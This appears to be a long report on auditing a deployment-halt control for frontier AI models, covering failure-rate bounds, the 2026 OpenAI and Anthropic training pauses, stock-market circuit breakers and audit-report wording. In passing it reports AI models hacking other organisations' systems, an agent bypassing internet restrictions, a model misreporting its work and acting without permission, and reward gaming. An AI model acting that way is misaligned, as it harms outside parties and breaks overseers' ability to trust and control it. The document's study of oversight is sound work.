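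The auditor should report the number of tests, the number of failures, the 95% bound and what the tests left out. The proof-test figures are better kept for planning, because nobody has measured λ for a halt rule, and the 0.2 and 60% used here are invented. A Bayesian estimate belongs in the audit report only if the auditor chose the prior before the tests and shows the results for several others. Otherwise, a developer could take the 10% from the example and announce that its control is 90% reliable after four tests, when a claim of that strength normally takes 29 tests.

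## What the pauses of 2026 show about controls when they are used

An auditor can't learn from a simulated trigger whether leaders would accept the consequences of a real halt. OpenAI and Anthropic each carried out real halts several times in 2026, so auditors now have some to examine. Most of these halts followed incidents in which the companies' own models, during training or testing, got into other organisations' systems or reached outside services without permission.

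For each pause, an auditor needs to know whether a written trigger caused it or leaders chose it, who decided, how long it took to detect the problem and decide to pause, what was exempt, and what ended the pause. The companies' public statements cover only some of this.

### OpenAI in July and August

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier, so it knew of the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

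OpenAI responded by blocking frontier models in its research clusters from any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. This pause lasted two weeks and was over by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August. OpenAI didn't publish the start or end date, so outsiders know only that the pause fell within the four weeks or so after the incident.

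A second pause, on 7 August, came much closer to following a written rule. Over a few days, tests of Astra had shown large gains in cybersecurity, and on the evening of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. In less than a day, it decided to pause all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, as announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

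This pause was narrower than the framework's halt on further development, because work that met the new requirements continued.

Work resumed in stages. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer than the two weeks, and restarted it on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so an auditor asking that day whether the pause had ended would have had to check each workload separately.

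### OpenAI in September

After an agent in a training run reached an outside service on 20 September, OpenAI announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). The Associated Press (September 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

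Both may have contributed. OpenAI decided within about five days if the incident on 20 September prompted the pause, but may have taken weeks if the summer incidents did. It promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It doesn't appear to have announced since whether this has happened.

On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI told the newspaper that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the models whose training it had paused a week earlier.

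An auditor should treat OpenAI's training pause and its cancelled release as separate decisions, because developers cancel releases for many reasons, and chief executive Sam Altman described this cancellation as part of the normal course of business. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latest models, citing safety concerns*, an NPR interview, the host describes the two as a single announcement.

Neither decision seems to have followed a written threshold. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but Jain's reasons concerned the model's behaviour. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told NPR that AI companies are improvising and that each weighs the evidence for and against a new system a little differently.

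### Anthropic in July and August

Anthropic was slow to detect its incidents but acted on them quickly. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives an unusually full timeline. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, and it stopped all such evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. It notified its testing partner and the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

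The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

Anthropic also paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the artificial settings in which a model practises tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August after a pause of several weeks, and internal and external cyber evaluations had also resumed. Some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review, and others pending a new version of a detector. Anthropic cites no rule that required either pause.

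Anthropic had already stopped work on a smaller scale. In February, it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. That restart is better evidence that its checkpoints work than any inspection of the saved files. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and reinstated those only after fixing them.

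Also in April, the company began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. An auditor could check whether each team met its criteria, but would have no such criteria to check if a pause ended because leaders felt confident.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of pause. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, so it postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that the delay was "not due to any safety or security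 incidents" and doesn't mention the conditional promises to delay in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The delay was still in effect on 3 December, when Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related projects. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

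Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't audit the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But the post does mention independent support in Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, which had already disclosed that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. As the post acknowledges, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move the date.

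The prospectus also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei's essay. An auditor should ask for the training schedule as it stood in early October, because a delay of exactly six weeks ends in January only if the original start date was 20 November or later. If Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November, the delay would be almost nine weeks even if pretraining began on 1 January.

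### The pauses compared

| Pause | Trigger or choice | From detection to decision | What carried on | State in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning | Choice, after an incident | Not published | Smaller-scale training | Ended by 18 August |
| OpenAI: the largest training run | Choice | Not published | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Ended on 28 August |
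| OpenAI: work on Astra | Closest to a written trigger | Less than a day after OpenAI's conclusion | Astra work that met the new requirements | Some runs still on hold on 1 September, with no later statement |
| OpenAI: the most capable models | Choice, after one or more incidents | About five days, or possibly weeks | Work on less capable models | No end announced |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Choice, after internal tests | Not published | Plans to train the same base model further | Release cancelled |
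| Anthropic: cyber evaluations | Choice, after incidents | The same day, but at least 12 weeks after the earliest incident | Other evaluations | Ended by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning | Choice, after incidents | Not published | Lower-risk training | Mostly ended by 31 August |
| Anthropic: pretraining of the next model | Choice | No incident to detect | Work on existing models, and releases on 9 November | Continuing |

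Neither company appears to have named the person who ordered any of these stops. An auditor could ask to see each order and check who signed it.

### Why a chosen pause says little about the trigger

To test a written trigger, an auditor needs a case in which its condition was met. When leaders choose to pause even though it has not been met, the auditor learns that the company can stop its machines, tolerate the delay and start again. That is useful, because the earlier tests stopped only a copy of the model or an invented launch that nobody minded losing. But in a voluntary pause, staff don't have to compare a score with a threshold, report it on time, or stop because the rule requires it.

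The chain of links in the first section gives a rough idea of how much a chosen pause should raise confidence in the whole control. With five independent links at 95% each, the control works about 77% of the time. If a successful pause raises the auditor's estimates for execution and holding from 95% to 99% each, that figure rises to about 84%. Even if those two links were perfect, the other three would limit it to about 86%.

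Leaders can also choose when to pause, but a trigger can occur at any time. In late September, thezvi argued that Anthropic had enough of a lead over its competitors to hold back its next large models. That may be good advice, but a company could just as easily get a dangerous test score when it is behind. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

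A developer could reasonably reply that stopping early is better than waiting for a threshold. OpenAI restricted work on Astra more than three weeks before it designated the model as Critical. If leaders always act before the trigger occurs, it will never occur, and the public will be safer.

But the public then has to rely on the leaders' judgement rather than on the rule, and the same leaders could decide to continue. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* quotes Altman explaining the August pause by recalling that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". An auditor can't test whether such a condition has been met.

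In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. In a later post, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out.

A chosen pause can reveal a gap in the written trigger if the company had to stop because of a danger that its framework doesn't measure. OpenAI came close to acknowledging such a gap in August, when it wrote that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". After any chosen pause, the auditor should ask whether the written rule ought to have required it and, if so, report the gap as a design fault, even if the pause went well.

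In the example, suppose the chief executive withdraws a model after a security incident, although the model has scored only 44%. Staff stop it on every live machine within six hours, and the fallback model takes over during a quiet night. The auditor can replace the evidence from the test copy with evidence from the live system. But the control is still dormant, and the auditor has learned nothing new about whether the committee reads its messages in time.

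### Stock-market halts that did fire

Stock exchange circuit breakers have tripped as written, because a fall in a public index sets them off. US exchanges adopted the first ones in October 1988, after the 1987 crash. They set the thresholds in points of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the lowest halted trading after a fall of 250 points, then about 12% of the index.

The rule went unused for nine years. By 1997, the exchanges had raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but the index had more than tripled. On 27 October 1997, it fell 350 points, or about 4.5%, and trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. for half an hour. About 25 minutes after the market reopened, the loss reached 550 points, and the second halt closed the market for the day. The next day, the index rose by more than 4%.

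The control operated as written, but its first use showed that the design was out of date. It closed the market after a fall that would barely have counted as a crisis in 1988. In 1998, regulators approved new thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, recalculated every quarter. These were too high to trigger a market-wide halt in May 2010, when prices fell about 9% and recovered within minutes. The current thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%, based on the broader S&P 500 index, took effect in 2013.

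AI developers' thresholds can become outdated in the same way. A score of 50% on a fixed test may mean something different in three years, once models have seen similar questions in training or learned to use better tools. Developers should recheck their thresholds on a schedule, as the exchanges did after 1998, rather than wait for the first halt to find out that they are wrong.

The 2013 thresholds went unused for seven years, until the pandemic. On 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7%, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended. They were meant only to give traders time to think, which they did, and the index still closed about 12% down on 16 March.

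Four successes in four real demands are stronger evidence than four successful simulations, but they still can't support a bound tighter than the 52.7% from the previous section. That bound assumes independent trials, whereas these four halts fell within eight trading days and relied on the same machines and staff. They also tested only the lowest of the three thresholds, and no market-wide fall has ever set off the halts at 13% or 20%.

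China's experience was much worse. Its circuit breaker came into force at the start of 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index crossed both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening, after four trading days.

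Like the US halts in 1997, the Chinese ones ran as written, so they would have passed a test of operating effectiveness. The fault was in the design, which set the two thresholds so close together that after a 5% fall, traders could see that the market might soon shut for the day. Many apparently rushed to sell while they still could, which pushed prices towards the second threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. The regulator accepted that the magnet effect had contributed to the fall, though it didn't blame the mechanism for most of it.

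A halt rule for AI could have a similar effect. A research team that expects a model to fail next week's test has a reason to run as many experiments on it as possible this week, and a sales team has a reason to sign customers before the score arrives. The example control allows both, because it doesn't require the test to finish before release. An auditor can check the usage logs for a rise in activity in the days before a result that staff expected to be bad.

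The comparison with stock markets is weaker because anyone can see when an index has fallen 7%, and the halt then applies to every firm at once, so no firm falls behind its rivals. An AI developer usually decides for itself whether its trigger has been met, using data that only it has, and stops alone. Its leaders can dispute that the trigger has been met and have a reason to, so the auditor needs much better records than an exchange would.

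### Auditing a first real use

When a dormant control is triggered for the first time, the auditor gets evidence that no test could provide, but some of it may disappear within days.

The auditor should ask the developer to suspend automatic deletion as soon as the trigger occurs. The records most easily lost are chat messages, alert histories, and logs that the software overwrites every week or two. The auditor also needs a copy of the rule as it stood that day, including any internal guidance, because staff may rewrite the rule as soon as they find a fault in it.

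The auditor should build the timeline from machine records first and use interviews to explain the gaps, because people who have just been through an emergency remember the order of events poorly and often think they gave an instruction earlier than they did. The timeline should start when the condition first existed, which may be long before anyone noticed it. For example, Anthropic's response would look almost immediate if timed from 23 July, when the company began its search, but it took at least 12 weeks from the first incident in April.

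The auditor compares the timeline with the rule, recording for each link what the rule required, what happened, and any difference. They should also classify the event. It was a real demand if the condition occurred and staff acted because of it. It was a chosen pause if leaders stopped for some other reason, even if the company later describes the pause as proof that its framework works. The trigger is disputed if the developer and the auditor can't agree on whether the condition occurred, as could easily happen with OpenAI's pause on 7 August.

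The first real use of a control may show that an earlier audit was wrong. If an auditor had reported in June 2026 that no model had left its test environment since the start of the year, the auditor would have to withdraw that finding for the whole period after Anthropic's discovery.

An ordinary sample would very probably not have prevented the mistake. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found six involved in the incidents. A random sample of 60 runs would have missed all six about 99.7% of the time, and even a sample of 10,000 would have missed them about 64% of the time. When one failure is found, the auditor should search all the records for others like it.

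The auditor should also reconsider every test that failed to predict the event. Anthropic acknowledges in its later assessment that its pre-release auditing did not reveal such severe misbehaviour, and it has since added tests for that behaviour. Other models had passed the same audits, so their results should be reviewed too.

Replaying the real event is also a good way to test the repair. After withdrawing a long-running model from internal use earlier in the year, OpenAI added new safeguards and replayed some of the sessions that had gone wrong. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and that OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. An auditor can similarly feed the original signal into the repaired control.

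### A first real use of the example control

Suppose that, in a later year, a model in the example scores 53%. Everyone involved remembers a fast and successful halt. The auditor collects the following records:

| Event | Record | Time since the score |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software saves the score | Results file, Tuesday 21:10 UTC | 0 |
| The safety lead acknowledges it | Chat log, Tuesday 17:30 Pacific time | 3 hours 20 minutes |
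| A committee member answers the phone | Call record, Wednesday 20:00 UTC | 22 hours 50 minutes |
| The last customer gets an answer from the developer's own machines | Serving log, Wednesday 20:55 UTC | 23 hours 45 minutes |
| The last customer gets an answer from the cloud partner's machines | Partner's log, Friday 23:40 UTC | 74 hours 30 minutes |

The chat log uses local time, seven hours behind UTC. An auditor who missed this would conclude that the safety lead had acknowledged the score before it existed.

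Both reports arrived on time, so the change from email to phone calls seems to have worked. The developer stopped its own machines within the amended rule's 24-hour limit. But the partner's customers kept using the model for three days, past both the 24-hour default and the original 72-hour limit. The staff's memories were accurate about the machines they could see.

The control therefore failed its first real demand after passing all four quarterly simulations. Treating all five as equivalent tests would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 52.7% to 65.7%. Reporting them separately would be more informative, because the simulations stopped only a copy and could not have found this fault. The auditor should withdraw the earlier conclusion about the stop, keep the one about reporting, and ask the developer to include the cloud partner in every future test.

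## Wording the conclusion when operation could not be tested

Until a real event triggers a control, an auditor has to report on it without anyone having seen it operate. Auditing standards let the auditor say so, but they also allow wording that makes a control that has never been needed sound like one that works.

### What the standards let an auditor say

The closest guidance is in the AICPA's guide to SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on how a service company protects its customers' data. The heading of paragraph 3.156, as shown in the table of contents on the bookseller World of Books' site, refers to controls that "Did Not Need to Operate" during the period. The *Subject Index* of the 2018 edition shortens this to controls that "did not operate". The shorter phrase also fits a control that staff should have used but ignored, so an auditor should prefer the longer one,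 and use it only after checking that the trigger was never met.

minware (2025), a company that analyses software teams' productivity, has published a SOC 2 report with typical wording. The accounting firm CBIZ examined its controls for the year to 30 September 2025. The controls for one criterion, which concerns removing data from equipment before disposal, had nothing to do that year. minware's management wrote that "the circumstances that warranted the operation of those controls did not occur". CBIZ repeated this in an emphasis-of-matter paragraph, which draws attention to a point without changing the opinion, and added that it therefore "did not test the operating effectiveness of those controls".

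In the opinion that immediately follows, CBIZ concludes that the controls in minware's description "operated effectively throughout the period", without excluding the ones that never operated. A reader who goes straight to the opinion would think that CBIZ had tested them all.

The international equivalent is ISAE 3402, which covers controls that matter to customers' financial reporting. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3402* (2022) includes operating effectiveness among the auditor's objectives only "where included in the scope of the engagement", so an auditor can report on design alone, as of a single date. But the auditor must refuse work whose scope is so limited that the report is unlikely to be useful. If the company asks to change the scope partway through, the auditor can agree only if there is a reasonable justification. A developer that asked for a design-only report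 just after its control failed a simulated trigger would struggle to justify the change.

ISAE 3402 wouldn't apply directly to a halt rule at an AI developer. An auditor would probably work under the more general ISAE 3000 and borrow ISAE 3402's distinction between design and operation.

In US financial audits, the PCAOB's AS 2201 requires one opinion on a company's internal control as a whole, as of a specified date. The auditor doesn't have to support an opinion on each control, so readers of a clean opinion can easily miss a dormant one. AS 6115, also from the PCAOB, covers only whether a previously reported material weakness still exists. It is a better model for a halt rule because its conclusion concerns one problem on one date.

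The Institute of Internal Auditors' 2024 standards, in force since January 2025, require internal auditors' final report on an assurance engagement to give a conclusion on the effectiveness of what they reviewed and explain any limits on the scope. For a dormant control, the auditor may have to conclude that they can't say whether it is effective, and explain why.

### Why "not tested" is neither a failure nor a pass

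Strike Graph tells its customers that non-occurrence "is not a control failure" and doesn't harm the conclusion of a SOC 2 report. This is fair to the company, which can't be at fault for not halting a model that never met the trigger. If auditors marked such controls as failures, companies would have a reason to leave emergency procedures out of their descriptions.

Missing records are treated differently from a control that never operated. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Can you fail a SOC 2 examination*, an auditor may modify the opinion if they can't get sufficient, appropriate evidence. This could happen if a developer had halted two models but kept no records.

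Auditors often accept thin evidence that an event never occurred. For a design-only report, Strike Graph suggests uploading a text file stating that no incidents have occurred. For a report on operation, it expects the auditor to want a screenshot of the incident list, even an empty one. An empty list can't rule out a missed trigger, so an auditor testing a halt rule also needs the logs and recomputed scores.

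Readers mistake non-occurrence for a pass partly because neither produces exceptions, and a dashboard with only red and green will usually show both as green. The mistake probably matters little for minware, whose customers don't choose its software for how it disposes of laptops. But for an AI developer, the untested control may be the one that regulators and the public care about most.

CBIZ also restricted its report to readers who understand internal control and its limitations. But developers' safety statements go to journalists, customers and politicians, most of whom won't know what an emphasis-of-matter paragraph is. The simplest remedy is to put the exception in the opinion sentence itself. An auditor could write that the controls "that operated during the period did so effectively" and then name the ones that did not operate.

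### Four statements instead of one

An auditor of a dormant control has evidence of four kinds, which differ in strength and age. Each needs its own statement.

| Statement | What it claims | Date | Scope to specify | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The control would meet its objective if people followed the documents | The day of the review | The version of each document, and the objective | When any of the documents changes, and at most after a year |
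| Readiness | The people, permissions and tools were in place | The day of each check | Which people, machines and partners the auditor checked | After a month for permissions, and sooner after a reorganisation |
| Simulated response | People responded to an artificial signal in a certain way | The days of the test | Where the signal entered, what stopped, and who knew | At the next scheduled test, or when the people or procedure change |
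| Real operation | The control did or did not act on real demands | A period with a start and an end | Which models and logs the auditor searched | It stays true of that period but doesn't extend past its end |

The expiry periods are judgements, as they were for the readiness test. Gomez and colleagues give some support for varying them. They expect evidence about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because attackers find new ways past its safeguards and developers change its architecture. Evidence about logging and access controls should last longer. A statement that the fallback model is safe may therefore expire before the statement about who can switch to it.

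Ordinary assurance reports already carry dates. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) covers the design of the security controls on its evaluation platform "as of August 1, 2025", so it doesn't cover later changes. CBIZ signed minware's report on 1 December, two months after the period it covered had ended, and warned that controls may become inadequate as conditions change. Neither report gives a date after which readers should stop relying on it. An auditor's report on a halt rule should include one, because years may pass before anyone uses the rule.

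The scope should also identify what the auditor left out. ISAE 3402 allows a "carve-out", in which a company's description mentions a subcontractor's services but excludes the subcontractor's controls. minware carved out its cloud providers this way. An AI developer could do the same with a cloud partner that hosts its models, and the auditor's statement about stopping a model would then cover only the developer's own machines. That limit should appear next to the statement.

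Merging the statements into one grade, such as "largely effective", lets a good result in one area hide a bad one in another. For example, a control with an excellent design can't stop anything if it lacks working permissions. If a board insists on a single grade, the auditor should use the worst of the design, readiness and simulation results, and report real operation separately.

### Who asks for these conclusions

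Outside reviewers are one source of demand. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses independent reviews of whether a developer follows its own framework. It distinguishes these from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and how the developer carries it out are good enough to control the risk.

For the example control, a compliance reviewer would report that nobody tested the ninth model, which broke the rule. An adequacy reviewer would also report that the rule lets staff keep using a model after a triggering score. A developer could comply perfectly with the rule despite this weakness.

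Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to improve behaviour, citing research that employees perform better when they anticipate an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to management. But reviews cost money and take up management time, and reviewers can leak secrets. An inaccurate review can also create a false sense of security, and so can an accurate review of a dormant control if readers misunderstand it.

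How much a review can conclude depends on what the reviewer sees. Homewood and colleagues propose three levels of ambition. The last row of the table gives this report's inference about which of the four statements each level could support.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an evaluation firm | An accounting firm and domain experts |
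| Evidence | Policies and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence of how procedures run, and technical systems |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What it could support for a halt rule | Part of the design statement | Design, and some of readiness | All four, if the developer has run simulations |

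A developer could therefore truthfully announce that a well-known accounting firm had reviewed its compliance when the firm had only read the policy, and the public would not learn whether anyone could stop a model.

Anthropic's commitment to outside review had a similar limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check that Anthropic had written a required report and sent it to the right people, but would not judge whether the report was right. If a halt had never been tested, such a reviewer would have almost nothing to examine except the procedure.

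Commitment 8 of the EU code of practice requires signatories to allocate responsibility for assuring the board that their processes for managing systemic risk are adequate. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code leaves developers to decide who provides this assurance and how, so an employee may write the board's report. Reporting only that a halt rule was "not triggered" would not meet the purpose of this commitment, because it doesn't address whether those processes are adequate.

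Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A halt rule written in 2026 could have been idle for two years by then, and auditors could easily write "no occurrence" every year without anyone asking for a simulation. An auditor can prevent this by reporting the time since the last simulation, which grows each year until someone runs another.

California's SB 53 also gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. A finding that staff skipped a required test could become evidence against the company. The auditor should agree with the board before the work starts that management may correct facts in the draft but may not soften the conclusions.

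### How developers scored on audit commitments

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published scores for the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Two of the criteria concern audits.

| Developer | Internal audit | External audit or review |
|---|---|---|
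| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver also scored 0% on internal audit. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for committing to annual external audits of compliance with its framework. OpenAI scored only 50%, for outside checks of its security and safeguards, because it did not commit to an audit of whether it follows its framework.

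These scores measure what developers wrote, and the researchers caution that practice may differ. For example, OpenAI could have an internal audit department that its framework never mentions. The scoring also involves judgement, but all 12 developers scored 0% on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and that result needs little interpretation. A carefully worded conclusion gives the public little protection if the developer can edit or withhold it.

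Some of the documents behind the 2025 scores have since changed. Anthropic's July 2026 policy keeps the annual outside review but drops the promise of incident procedures and exercises, which had helped the company score 50% on escalation. OpenAI published an additional governance framework in May 2026. The scores therefore also reflect only the documents as they stood in 2025, and anyone citing them should check the current versions first.

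### Whether a missing exercise is a deficiency

If a developer has promised to run exercises, the exercise is a control with its own schedule, and missing one is a deviation whether or not the halt was ever needed. NVIDIA scored 75% on escalation procedures partly because it commits to "regular safety drills", but an auditor would need to know what "regular" means to decide whether a drill was late.

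The harder case is a developer that has promised nothing. A compliance reviewer has no rule to compare with the facts, and the developer can reasonably object to an auditor who invents one. An auditor assessing adequacy has more to work with, because a control is deficient if the person performing it lacks the necessary competence. AuditBoard, an audit-software company, gives the example of a small business whose only accountant quits, leaving an inexperienced clerk to reconcile the bank statements. The control is deficient as soon as the clerk takes over, even if the clerk has not made a mistake.

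A committee that has never practised ordering a halt is in a similar position to the clerk, except that the clerk lacks a known skill, while the committee's members may be experienced executives who would decide well. Because the missing exercise only leaves their competence unproven, an auditor shouldn't report that they are incompetent.

I would still report the lack of testing as a deficiency when the control protects against catastrophic harm, depends on people deciding within hours, and has no other evidence that it works, such as a recent real pause by the same people. The deficiency is in how the developer checks its control, since it could easily have found out whether the control works and chose not to. The auditor and the board should agree on this criterion before the audit begins, so that the auditor isn't seen as inventing rules. For a less dangerous or largely automatic control,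 an observation without a formal finding is probably enough.

### Whether a board should accept "not tested"

A board has to accept a conclusion that real operation could not be tested, because nobody can produce a real demand on request. Pressing for one could lead management to describe a pause it chose for other reasons as proof that the trigger works, or to set a threshold so low that the first halt is trivial.

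The board doesn't have to accept "not tested" for design, readiness or simulated response. Management can test all of these within weeks, so leaving them untested is a decision about effort. As an invented example, suppose the board puts the chance of a triggering score in the next year at 10% and expects an untested control to fail half the time. The chance of a hazardous model staying on sale is then 5%. If testing and repairs cut the failure rate to 10%, that chance falls to 1%. A board that finds 5% intolerable has a reason to order the tests before the next launch.

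Few boards have written down how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. This weakens a protection in the internal auditors' standards, which require the head of internal audit to go to the board if management accepts more risk than the organisation tolerates and won't change course. Without a stated tolerance, the head of internal audit has little basis for showing that management has accepted too much risk.

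A board that receives a conclusion of "not tested" can accept it until a fixed date, order a test, or restrict whatever depends on the control in the meantime. In the example, the board could withhold each model from customers until its score is in.

The board can also make part of the control operate more often. For example, it could require staff to report any score of 40% or more to the safety lead and the committee, without stopping anything. The 41% score in the audit year would then have given the auditor at least one real report to time. This would replace some simulated evidence with real evidence for little extra work, but it wouldn't test the decision or the stop, and too many reports could teach the committee to ignore them.

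### The example control

Suppose the audit year ended on 31 December and the auditor reports on 28 February, after the first simulation and the tabletop exercise. Management drafts this line for the annual report:

> No exceptions were noted in the operation of the deployment halt during the year.

The sentence is literally true, since there was no halt in which to find an exception. A reader would take it to mean that the halt works. The auditor's conclusion is longer:

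> Internal Audit cannot conclude that the deployment halt would work if a model scored 50% or more. Internal Audit reviewed the halt's design on 26 January. The amended rule would withdraw a model from customers within 24 hours of a triggering score if staff followed it and nobody ordered a rerun. The rule does not specify how to run the test, what happens during a rerun, how to combine two scores, or when a halted model may return, and it does not cover use by staff. The design statement lapses when the rule or a related document changes, and no later than 26 January next year. In a readiness test on 2 February, three of the six people on the access list could stop a test copy of the model. The fallback model can handle 60% of requests at peak traffic, but nobody has tested it for hazardous capability with tools. Internal Audit did not check the cloud partner's machines. The readiness statement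 lapses on 2 March. In simulations between 9 and 18 February, the board's safety committee acknowledged an artificial score after 31 hours, against a limit of 24. Staff stopped a test copy at hour 50, within the original 72-hour limit, with the automatic 24-hour withdrawal switched off. In a tabletop exercise, the decision-makers recognised the trigger but gave no clear order about the launch. These tests did not cover the live service, and the statement about them lapses on 9 May, or earlier if the reporting procedure changes. Internal Audit could not test real operation because the developer recorded no halt between 1 January and 31 December. None of the eight registered scores reached 50%. The highest was 41%, or 47% when staff reran the test with tools, and nobody has rerun the other seven. Staff also used a ninth model that nobody tested, which breached the rule. Internal Audit therefore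 cannot confirm that the trigger was never met. The statement on real operation does not cover any later period.

The last paragraph does not state that the triggering event did not occur. The auditor would need a result for the ninth model and reruns of the other seven before writing that the control "did not need to operate".

If the annual report has room for only one sentence, the auditor can offer a short, accurate one: "The halt has never been used, only half of the people listed to carry it out could do so, and its first simulation missed a reporting deadline." If management doesn't want to publish it, the board can decide whether to leave the halt out of the report or repair it before reporting on it.

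The auditor has to update the conclusion as evidence arrives. After the switch to phone calls and a year of quarterly simulations, the auditor would report four passes since the repair and one failure before it in the third statement, and add that four passes can't rule out a failure rate of about half. The fourth statement would stay "not tested" until the first real demand, when the cloud partner's machines stop too late. The entry for real operation then becomes "one demand, failed", and the auditor should send the correction to everyone who received the earlier report.
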